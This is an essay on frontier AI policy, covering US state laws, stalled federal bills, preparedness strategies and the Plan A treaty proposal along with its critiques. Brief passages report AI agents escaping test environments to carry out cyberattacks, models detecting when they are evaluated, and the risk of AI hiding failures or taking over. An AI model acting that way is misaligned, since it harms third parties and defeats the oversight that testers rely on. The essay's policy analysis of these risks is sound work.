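The final version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes how it borrows California's thresholds and much of its language. It is stricter in some respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, and a new state office can write further rules on reporting and publication. Large developers that are privately held must also disclose who owns 5% or more of the company.

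Illinois then added audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. The audit requirement doesn't begin until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A compliance audit also covers less than the audits proposed in the joint essay, which would examine the safety of the systems themselves, including during training.

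Varona (2026) reported in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* that the Illinois House of Representatives passed the bill unanimously. Two years earlier, Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which also included audits. A measure can evidently go from contested to uncontroversial quite quickly, although SB 1047 contained other duties that people disliked more.

State laws can have wide effects because the same few companies sell their models everywhere. Dougherty (2026), writing for Capitol News Illinois, reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three states' laws "essentially a national framework".

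### Why there is still no federal law

In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan observed that even the measures both camps support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, had led to no concrete federal action. They blame the way Washington works, because resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, and many agencies to cooperate, in a system where ways to block action have accumulated for decades. But a president who wants to restrict AI companies can often act alone, and the companies bear the burden.

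Most federal steps since then have been voluntary. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes a programme Trump ordered in June 2026 for companies to give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House, promising internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these promises into law.

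In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill with stronger duties. It would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give those auditors full access to records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, far more than the maximum for a single violation in California.

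But the draft would also stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected within days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In July 2025, the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 against a freeze on state AI laws. Much of the fight was over whether states or Congress should regulate AI, which people can disagree about even when they share a forecast and support the same audits.

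Obernolte and Trahan later divided the draft into separate bills. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported on 23 July that the part on the most powerful models had become the FRONTIER Act. In September Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman, said that both large AI developers and safety advocates supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits, and that this part of the debate could move quickly. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the package's bills had reached the House floor.

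By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and was prepared to proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would let states keep stricter laws. It would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to develop new models largely without people, which brings it closer to the joint essay on that point. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, and Democrats won control of both chambers in November, so the bill's prospects may be better in 2027. But Kapoor and Narayanan's remark still holds for binding federal duties on transparency and audits.

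Meanwhile, in June 2026, the Commerce Department took the drastic step of ordering Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to two of its newest models, after a report that users had got past their safeguards. TAG24's *Trump sets White House meeting with top AI execs* reports that the company had to take both models offline for more than two weeks. Neither the joint essay nor Narayanan and Kapoor's list recommends anything like this. The suspension lacked broad expert support but took effect quickly because one department could order it, while audits supported by the two camps, several companies and members of both parties were still waiting for a vote.

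Agreement among experts removes only the objection that a policy would do harm if a particular forecast proved right. The policy can still fail because it costs a company money, because states and Congress both want to control it, or because legislators run out of time. This makes it harder to dismiss the claim that policies every forecast supports give up expected value, since they are more likely to crowd out something better if they take a great deal of political effort. It also weakens the assumption that governments can adopt only such policies, though an order that a department can lift within weeks is a poor substitute for a lasting law.

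## Whether modest measures make stronger action possible later

The state AI laws change little about how companies build AI, and supporters often value them for what they might lead to. If those supporters are right, the earlier tables undervalued the transparency rule because they included only its direct effects.

A modest measure could make stronger action easier in four ways:

- Information. A company reports an incident, or an employee reveals one, and officials learn about a danger sooner than they otherwise would.
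- Institutions. An agency hires people who understand AI and gets practice in handling companies' secrets, so it is less likely to blunder in an emergency.
- Legal powers in reserve. Legislators pass a rule that takes effect only if something specific happens, so nobody has to win a vote in the middle of a crisis.
- Political expectations. Once politicians have regulated AI a little, regulating it more may seem normal. It may also seem unnecessary.

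Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend California's SB 53 mainly on the first ground. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while late ones leave people exposed to serious risks. In their view, SB 53 eases the dilemma by making companies produce evidence that policymakers can use later. Dean Ball advised on their report before he moved to OpenAI.

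### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, turn this defence into a whole strategy. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while spending lavishly on the ability to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
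2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the systems exist.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reject the ten-year date, but they support many of the same measures for their own reasons.

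The strategy differs from simply waiting, which some libertarian writers favour. Winter and Bullock reply that nobody would let the market decide who may own nuclear weapons, and that an unprepared government will probably regulate harshly and badly once the public demands action. They also reject the strict precautionary approach of banning AI until developers prove it safe, because regulation can do more harm than the risk it targets and powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They don't trust governments to write detailed rules in advance either. The United States wrote such rules for home taping in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, and personal computers made the act mostly obsolete almost at once.

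Their recommended steps include:

- requiring companies to publish their safety policies and to report more sensitive details privately to a federal agency, with audits to follow;
- protecting employees who report serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a law;
- funding government tests of AI models, and giving the federal testing centre a firm legal basis;
- hiring AI experts, perhaps including a reserve corps that the government could call on in an emergency;
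- setting security standards that make it harder to steal models;
- leaving state laws alone until Congress has decided what should replace them.

Most of this would place very little burden on companies. One reporting rule, which the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months.

Winter and Bullock also want rules that regulators can update. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, and changing that threshold would have taken a new bill. Months after the legislature passed SB 1047, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

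The "radical" part is that Winter and Bullock think governments should put an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital into these steps. In their view, even a 5% chance of helping with so large a transition would justify this. That may be reasonable for money, but legislators have limited political capital.

Winter and Bullock respond to several objections. Some critics worry that agencies with new powers will look for excuses to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that hiring experts and collecting reports are hard to abuse. Others object that flexible rules bypass legislatures. Winter and Bullock accept some tension there, but expect an unprepared government to panic and act much less democratically. To people who think private governance is enough, they reply that even Ball's proposal needs a capable public office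 to oversee the private regulators.

They worry more about the remaining objection, that governments might use their new capacity to entrench themselves, so they leave out any expansion of emergency powers. In their view, the American government appears to be abusing such powers in a contract dispute with Anthropic. The restriction is sensible, but it weakens the strategy where speed matters most, because officials who are well informed about a dangerous project might still have only their existing powers to stop it.

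### When preparing beats acting now

In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) argues that this approach is better than the status quo under most worldviews. One reader replied that the harder problem is deciding when to use the powers a government has built up. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that decision.

Suppose a strong measure gains 60 in a dangerous world, which has a probability of 20%, and loses 8 otherwise. Acting now has an expected value of 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 8 = 5.6. Preparing costs 1 in either case. It gains the same 60 only if the world is dangerous and a warning comes in time for the government to act on it. If the chance of such a warning is q, then

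expected value of preparing = 0.2 × 60 × q − 1 = 12q − 1

Preparing beats acting now when q exceeds 55%. People with other credences need other values of q:

| Credence in the dangerous world | Expected value of acting now | Preparing beats acting now if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.2 | 0% |
| 15% | 2.2 | 36% |
| 20% | 5.6 | 55% |
| 30% | 12.4 | 74% |
| 50% | 26.0 | 90% |

At a credence of 10%, preparing is always better than acting now, though doing nothing is better than both if q is below 17%. At a credence above 87.5%, acting now is the best choice even if a timely warning is certain.

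Preparing is much easier to justify over waiting than over acting now. An unprepared government might still react in time, so the benefit of preparing is the increase in that chance. At 20% credence, preparing is worthwhile if it raises the chance by more than 8.3 percentage points (1 divided by 12). Bullock's claim about the status quo requires only that preparing meet this threshold. Someone can accept that claim and still think acting now is better than preparing, because that comparison depends on whether q is above 55%.

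The 55% threshold depends on the assumptions. If a late start cuts the gain from 60 to 45, q has to exceed 73%, and if it cuts the gain below 33, no warning is reliable enough. False alarms also raise the threshold, to 68% if the government has a 25% chance of acting when the world is safe.

Political feasibility, however, favors preparing first. Winter and Bullock say that an international ban on frontier AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so people who want one should support preparation in the meantime. If a campaign for the strong measure has a 10% chance of success, its expected value falls from 5.6 to 0.56. Preparing then has the higher expected value if q exceeds 13%, assuming the preparations themselves can pass.

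### How likely a timely warning is

A warning is useful only if the danger appears early, somebody recognises it, and the government responds in time. If each step has an 80% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, q, the chance that all three succeed, is only 51%.

Fast progress lowers all three chances. In Illinois, companies won't have to report safety incidents, publish their frameworks or set up whistleblower channels until 1 January 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding is mid-2028, so on his forecast those duties could produce information for about six months before then. Winter and Bullock add that institutions handle exponential trends badly. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or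 fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year.

AI models that detect tests are a harder problem. MichaelDickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, expects that an AI clever enough to kill everyone would also be clever enough to fool its testers. Tests may therefore work worst in the dangerous world, and q in the formula is the chance of a warning in that world. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), gives this worry some support. It reports more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated than earlier models had shown.

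But some warnings arrive before a catastrophe. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes how AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and carried out cyberattacks on other companies. In response, California's governor asked within weeks for proposals for stricter rules, but President Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

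The incidents suggest that a government's response may be the weakest of the three steps. Expert staff and reserve powers could strengthen it, but only if the people in charge want to use them. A reader of Bullock's article also pointed to a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that the president can fire at will the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission, which has handled much of American technology regulation. An agency whose leaders can be fired this way can quickly lose its expertise and independence.

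None of this gives a number for q. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually and to fail visibly could reasonably put it at 70%, and someone who expects a secret intelligence explosion might put it at 10%.

### Whether small steps lead to large ones

Even with a perfect warning, politicians have to be willing to act, and passing a weak law might make them more or less willing. Psychologists have studied this question on a smaller scale through the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

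Evidence for the foot-in-the-door effect is mixed. MichaelDickens reads a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues as showing uncertain evidence that sometimes runs in the opposite direction. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, list the same paper among those that reliably find the effect. In their own review of 217 results from 31,242 people, a first good deed reliably led to more good behaviour only in foot-in-the-door studies that asked for things like volunteering or donations, where the effect was moderate (0.44 standard deviations).

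An older meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found that starting with a small request had only a small effect even under the best conditions, with a correlation of 0.17. Making a large request that people refuse, then quickly asking for less, worked about as well, with a correlation of 0.15. California's legislators did something similar when they followed the vetoed SB 1047 with the milder SB 53, but a year passed between the two. These studies therefore give little reason to prefer starting small, and a person's decision about whether to give blood is a poor guide to how a legislature will act.

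The opposite possibility is regulation fatigue, where people feel that existing rules have dealt with the problem. Survey experiments on climate policy have found a similar effect. When people could choose only a carbon tax or nothing, 70% supported the tax. When they could also sign households up for green electricity by default, support for the tax fell to 55%. Among graduates of a public policy school, support fell from 76% to 59% if they considered the green default first. A default for pension savings did not reduce support for the tax.

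The drop disappeared when the experimenters explained how little the green default would achieve. Raimi (2022) notes that crowding out is often small and isn't inevitable. Someone who wants strong AI rules could therefore support a transparency law while admitting how little it does, which is roughly what MichaelDickens recommends.

Climate policy also offers evidence from real governments. *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) studied large emitters that had put a national price on carbon by the end of 2020. These countries nearly always adopted the carbon price last, after subsidies, regulations, research funding and other measures, and took between 5 and 18 years on average to do so. Countries that had adopted more of the earlier policies tended to set a higher price.

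Early measures could plausibly make a carbon price easier to adopt. Subsidies and research make clean energy cheaper, which makes a carbon price less costly, and they create companies that profit from stricter policy. But the order in which policies were adopted doesn't prove that the early ones led to the carbon price. A government that already planned a carbon price might have introduced subsidies first to reduce its burden. The sequences also come only from countries that eventually adopted a carbon price. About 150 countries, with 85% of the world's emissions, still had none at the end of 2020. The study also leaves out pioneers such as Sweden and Norway because the data on their other policies are incomplete.

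Independent auditors could become the AI counterpart of the clean energy industry. In September 2026 California passed two laws that set up a register of AI auditors and an official credential for some of them. No company has to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, but an audit may help a company in court. Firms that sell voluntary audits would have an obvious reason to lobby for compulsory ones. But if compulsory audits took as long to arrive as carbon pricing did, they would come far too late for anyone who expects superintelligence by the early 2030s.

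The treaties on the ozone layer moved much faster. Governments signed a convention with no binding limits in 1985 and added the first limits in 1987, in the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). They tightened them in London in 1990, Copenhagen in 1992 and Vienna in 1995. The protocol allowed its members to revise the controls on the basis of regular scientific assessments. The EEC's *Council Decision of 12 December 1991*, for example, justifies the London changes by recent findings that the original limits were too weak.

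The Montreal Protocol is the best example in favor of starting with a modest measure, and it worked through information and a built-in procedure for revision as much as through changed attitudes. AI policy could copy the procedure, but assessments would be harder because AI systems, unlike chlorofluorocarbons, can behave differently when they are being measured.

California's experience so far closely matches neither history. SB 53 took effect in 2026, and by September the governor was considering parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including an emergency shutdown switch. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) presents SB 53 as a baseline and cites recent attempts by AI agents to defeat companies' security. But SB 53 required companies to report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, which advocates of tougher rules consider too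 narrow to cover hacking incidents like these. Anthropic disclosed its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

SB 53's information route therefore seems to have done little here. The law did give officials something to build on. The order calls for independent checks of the safety frameworks that SB 53 made compulsory, and for a wider duty to report incidents. Nobody can know whether the legislature would have gone straight to a stronger law in 2026 without SB 53.

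### Eight weak rules and what each could do

MichaelDickens wants an international ban on superintelligence until somebody can prove it safe, and asks how much the risk of extinction would fall under weaker rules in the meantime.

| Measure | How it could reduce extinction risk | His main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Foreign rivals fall behind, which eases the race and leaves more time for safety work | American companies mostly race each other |
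| Safety standards body | Companies can copy good practice, and somebody is ready to oversee later rules | None stated |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Officials and the public see the danger, and a later law could order shutdowns based on the results | Models recognise tests, and companies may aim for good scores |
| Published safety frameworks | Companies must have a plan, and outsiders can press them to improve it | Most already publish one, and the duty may encourage empty promises |
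| Advance notice of large training runs | The government knows who is training what, which later limits would require | It does little alone |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees expose dangerous conduct, which builds support for strong rules | The effect is probably small |
| Incident reporting | Frightening events become known | Incidents may not happen, may go unnoticed or may come too late |
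| Security rules against theft | Rivals and criminals can't take the leading models | Rules that worked would be too strict to call weak |

Export controls and security rules would work mainly by slowing rivals or keeping models from people who shouldn't have them. The value of the other six measures depends largely on someone taking stronger action later, so anyone who thinks q is low should value them less.

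MichaelDickens counts the opportunity cost as the main drawback, but points out that publicly endorsing SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act gave up almost nothing, since no stronger bill was competing with them. An organisation that demands a worldwide halt and also backs transparency rules may confuse a few people, though he expects most to understand. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) criticises writers who agree that catastrophic risks call for targeted laws but then oppose the actual bills. MichaelDickens doesn't oppose such bills, and is glad when even weak rules pass.

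He still prefers to put extra effort into strong rules, because he doubts that weak ones can prevent extinction on their own and thinks there may be little time left. In the terms of the example, he gives the dangerous world a high probability and q a low value, and either would favour acting now. His position is weakest on feasibility, since extra effort on an international ban may achieve nothing. He admits that his arguments are far from definitive, and that the right choice for people who work in policy probably depends on their job.

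### The risk of locking in a bad path

Winter and Bullock share some of Ball's worry about path dependency, saying that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. The EU's AI Act lets officials update many details, but the act itself places some duties on models rather than on the companies that make them. It is now often unclear whether altering an existing model creates a new one with its own obligations. Switching to Ball's company-based approach would require changing the act.

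The result in the example depends heavily on whether a government can repeal the strong measure. The loss of 8 from acting in a safe world is based on the assumption that it can do so once the measure proves unnecessary. If repeal is slow or impossible and the loss is 15, acting now has an expected value of zero, and preparing has the higher expected value once q exceeds about 8%.

Even information rules can work badly as circumstances change. In his interview with Wiblin, Ball gives the example of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Officials who use AI at work may create records that anyone can ask to see, so young staff members use it on their personal accounts instead. As a result, a law intended to make government more open has hidden some of its work. A badly written reporting rule could similarly lead AI companies to stop writing down their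 safety concerns.

These are good reasons to include expiry dates and regular reviews, but they don't clearly favour waiting, because AI companies create path dependency too. Ball says it would be "a really big problem" if OpenAI became worth $50 trillion, and compares this to South Korea, where he says about 30 families own companies that account for about 60% of the economy. If a government waits until it understands the technology, a company of that size may by then be able to block whatever it decides to do.

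## What strong measures backed by one worldview would gain and cost

If companies could grow too powerful to regulate while governments wait, people who expect superintelligence soon have a reason to act before the evidence is in. Plan A, the joint regime that Alexander prefers, is probably the most detailed proposal for acting early. It appeared in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which, unlike *AI 2027*, is a recommendation. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

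### The deal

The scenario's United States makes only good decisions, while other countries pursue their own interests and try to thwart it when that pays. The deal therefore has to work even if each government expects the other to cheat. Alexander describes the main steps on Astral Codex Ten:

1. The two governments take joint control of new AI chips. Only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can check that they go to licensed customers.
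2. They find the chips already in use. Most sit in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The authors estimate that governments could locate 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check what the other is computing. The monitoring equipment needs another one to two years of development.
4. They set a shared ceiling on how capable AI may become, and raise it together.

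Private companies would still train and sell models. In the mid-2030s the two countries would stop raising the limit on AI capability, at about the level of the best human experts, and set huge numbers of AI systems at that level to work on making superintelligence safe. Until that work succeeded, people would rely on guarded data centres and constant monitoring to keep the systems under control.

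The authors don't want the pause to last much longer than necessary, because they expect the deal to weaken over time. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and Alexander says the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. A government that hid 1.5% of its chips might build something dangerous after a little more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware too small for inspectors to find.

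The economy and society would still change quickly during this slowdown. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with him on the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that the scenario has the economy growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a public dividend.

### What the authors expect to gain

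They mostly expect to gain time. Larsen told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Kokotajlo argues that developers can't just fix each problem as it appears, because a clever AI with the wrong goals would hide some failures until it was too late. He also expects that developers will have to stop and redo some training runs several times on the way to superintelligence.

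Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. Even with Plan A, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". If the two estimates refer to roughly the same danger, the plan would reduce that danger by at least 35 percentage points. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. A campaign that raised that chance by one percentage point would therefore reduce the danger by about a third of a point, a very large benefit for anyone who accepts the estimates.

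The AI Futures Project isn't sure that Plan A is the best option, even on its own forecast. In replies to readers of the project's announcement, Kokotajlo said that Plan S, a complete shutdown of frontier AI development, "might even be better". The project ranks Plan S lower mainly because it expects a shutdown to be unstable and hard to get governments to accept.

### When a broken deal is worse than none

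Plan A slows the improvement of algorithms but lets countries keep building data centres. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would originally have taken a year might take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, or less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

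The proposal would put each country's data centres within the other's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular signals from the other. A country that caught its rival cheating could then destroy the rival's computing power, but the rival would do the same in return.

Davidson doubts that governments could detect cheating within days, or that they would carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks could here deter a country from punishing a violation. To prevent a quick rebuild, the punishing country would also have to destroy its rival's chip factories and robots, and would lose its own. By that stage, these would make up most of the physical economy of both countries.

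How much this matters depends on the risk without a deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if the deal lasts and 70% if it collapses.

| Chance of catastrophe without a deal | The deal reduces risk if its chance of collapse is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 30% | 38% |
| 50% | 69% |

So Plan A could do harm even if superintelligence is coming, if the danger is modest. Davidson is still sympathetic to the plan, and leans towards a version that bans new data centres and lets algorithms improve slowly. Governments could later allow more construction if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to tear down existing data centres. The drawbacks are that algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that the resulting systems may be harder to understand.

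The United States would also give up much of its lead. In the scenario, its share of the world's AI computing power falls from about 80% to 35%, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. Davidson worries that China could then win a renewed race and rule the world, though he thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of Chinese rule.

### What Plan A costs if AI is normal

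Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected to Alexander's remark that "none of this really matters" if AI brings only a few pleasant innovations. One replied that a slowdown would delay those innovations and make the world worse for no reason. Another pointed out that stopping AI a decade ago would have deprived biologists of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A reader who defended Alexander thought the harm would mostly be a few more years of problems that society already puts up with. Someone answered that this leaves out enforcement, and imagined armed agents raiding homes and offices in search of illegal data centres.

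Some people who expect superintelligence soon don't accept Alexander's remark. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the costs in a world without superintelligence "quite real". He thinks adopting the plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050, and that anyone who expects it not to come by then should oppose the plan.

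The ceiling itself might cost little in a normal world. If AI never approaches the level of the best human experts, a pause at that level never takes effect. The bigger costs come from the rest of the system:

- Regulators could ban useful methods on the way up. In the scenario a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn on the job in 2031, and the two governments ban it despite its huge economic value.
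- AI companies would have to publish their research methods. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the authors accept that this removes much of the commercial reason to invent new algorithms, and call that "a feature, not a bug". If AI is normal, it is simply a loss.
- Governments could read much of what people ask AI systems. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, reports that the plan caps the computing power on which companies would reliably delete users' queries at a millionth of the cap for computing without such protection.
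- Each country would hand its main rival the power to cripple a growing part of its economy.

The team has answered the charge only in part. One member wrote under the response to Krier, a policy researcher at Google DeepMind, that the plan's policies "only make sense" if AI can become much smarter than people. The same member granted that involving governments more deeply in AI is a downside for anyone who expects them to do it badly. Alexander adds that the pace is provisional, and that the team would recommend going faster if the evidence in the 2030s justified it. That would limit the losses from the ceiling, but it wouldn't remove the inspections or the foreign control over data centres. One reader of Astral Codex Ten wanted the team to explain how the plan should change if AI stopped improving itself, which seems fair.

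The scenario also has a safeguard in that the government acts only after several shocks like the one in 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials. A reader who considers AI a normal technology was "basically fine" with the plan on that condition, because he doesn't expect those shocks. But a series of serious cyberattacks could happen even if AI is a normal technology, and frightened officials might take it as proof that superintelligence was near.

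### Whether governments can keep AI from spreading

Narayanan and Kapoor think a regime like this would fail to achieve even its own goal. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare it to the control of nuclear weapons, which took decades of diplomacy, constant inspections and sometimes military force. That system was partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They say AI has no comparable requirement, since the basic techniques are widely known and rival states can match the leading models within months.

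Plan A argues that chips are the bottleneck. Kokotajlo says about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. Smuggling shows how hard the rest might be to find. The research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China's government wasn't helping to look for those chips, though the deal would require it to. But a government that meant to cheat could start with chips that can't be traced through sales records.

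Both sides expect control to weaken over time, but they disagree about how long it would last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect nonproliferation to delay the spread of AI by a few months, while Alexander thinks a deal could hold for a decade or two before cheap hardware undermined it. Controls on chips might well last longer than controls on models, because copying a model takes far less effort than building a chip factory. But this argument holds only if dangerous AI keeps needing enormous computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could make the controls fail, and that the damage would be greater if governments had neglected other defences.

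They also expect weak controls to lead to harsher ones, because a government trying to stop capabilities from spreading would have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and then perhaps require approval for each release. The next powerful digital technology would bring the same demands for control. In the 1990s the American government put export controls on encryption software, sought a way to read private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. After years of dispute, court rulings and executive action rolled these restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The episode is a good warning about needless restrictions, but it also shows that a government can reverse them.

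Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it has three features, each of which they think raises the standard of justification. Plan A clearly has at least one of them.

- It acts on harms that people expect but haven't yet seen. Plan A does this, even if alarming incidents come first.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm. This applies when a government restricts a company because criminals might misuse its model. It applies much less if the fear is that the company's own system will escape control, since the company built it.
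- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through emergency orders. A president could make the deal that way, but could also ask Congress to approve it.

The second feature shows why the two camps fail to address each other's arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor think mainly of misuse. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI itself pursues harmful goals, a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that risks in this category should get less attention.

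Narayanan and Kapoor also ask advocates of strong intervention to say where they would stop. Plan A is more specific about this than most proposals because it names the methods of control and would bar new advanced open models. It is much vaguer about who decides what to prohibit. In the scenario, the two presidents bargain and threaten each other over the learning method. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that neither country would sign an agreement without a better procedure for settling disputes. Kokotajlo's team replied that they would welcome such a procedure.

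### Releasing open models

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves bet that wide access makes society safer. Open models create competition and let independent researchers study AI's risks. They point to free, downloadable programs that have outperformed people for years at finding security flaws in software. Defenders used these programs to repair their systems first, often because they had better access to those systems than attackers did. They admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful. When viruses and worms first spread online, teenagers could bring down major websites.

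The AI Futures Project wants openness too, but about research methods. In its response to Krier, it argues that training code and data reveal more about a developer's intentions than a finished model does. A criminal also needs far less computing power to remove the safeguards from a finished model than to train a new one from published code. Some readers disagreed that code and data are more useful for auditing, because they have more tools to examine a finished model than to examine its training data. The author who replied conceded that outsiders could see only some of that data directly.

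Publishing methods is irreversible. The proposed deal would limit algorithmic progress partly because algorithms can't be unlearned once discovered, yet its transparency rule would spread any discoveries companies still made. If the deal collapsed, anyone could use the methods that regulators had banned.

Narayanan and Kapoor are ready to change course, but a new policy can't recall a model that has already been released, so the danger has to be noticed before the dangerous model is released. A delay would help. In the three-world example, wide release has an expected value of 1.3, which is 3.3 of benefits minus 2 of harm. Suppose developers wait six months before each open release while outsiders test the closed version, and that this loses a quarter of the benefits but prevents 60% of the harm. The expected value rises to about 1.7. With the same loss of benefits, the delay raises expected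 value if it prevents more than about 41% of the harm.

### Idle bets and harmful bets

If the worldview behind them proves wrong, some strong measures only waste the money spent on them, while others do further harm. A strict veto rule rejects both kinds, since wasted money also leaves people slightly worse off than doing nothing. That is a poor reason to reject a measure that can only waste money, because its backers know in advance the most they can lose.

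| Bet | Result if its worldview is wrong | Reversible? | Who bears the cost | Smaller or conditional version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Wasted money, or tools with other uses | Yes, except for the spending | Funders and taxpayers | Hardly needed, as it is already small |
| A treaty freeze like Plan A | Lost innovation and intrusive controls | The rules are, but the lost years aren't | AI companies, their customers and people waiting for new treatments | Limits at home first, or a freeze that starts on a warning |
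| Open release of leading models | Dangerous systems that nobody can withdraw | The policy is, but each release isn't | Anyone a misused or uncontrolled system might harm | Delayed release, or access for approved researchers |

Verification research is the clearest example of a bet whose main downside is that it might go unused. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Some of the research would be useful even in a normal world. The American security think tank CNAS (2025) recommended software that lets a chip's owner prove the chip is not in China, simply to enforce existing export controls.

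A measure that sits unused can still do harm if somebody later misuses it. Equipment that lets inspectors see what a data centre is computing could also let a government spy on its citizens. But spying would take a second decision, which voters and courts would have a chance to stop, whereas an open release or a freeze has its effects directly.

The rules of a freeze may be harder to reverse than the table suggests, because a freeze creates supporters. These include the officials who run the inspections and the trailing companies that benefit from limits on the leader. An expiry date would at least require those supporters to win the case for renewing the rules.

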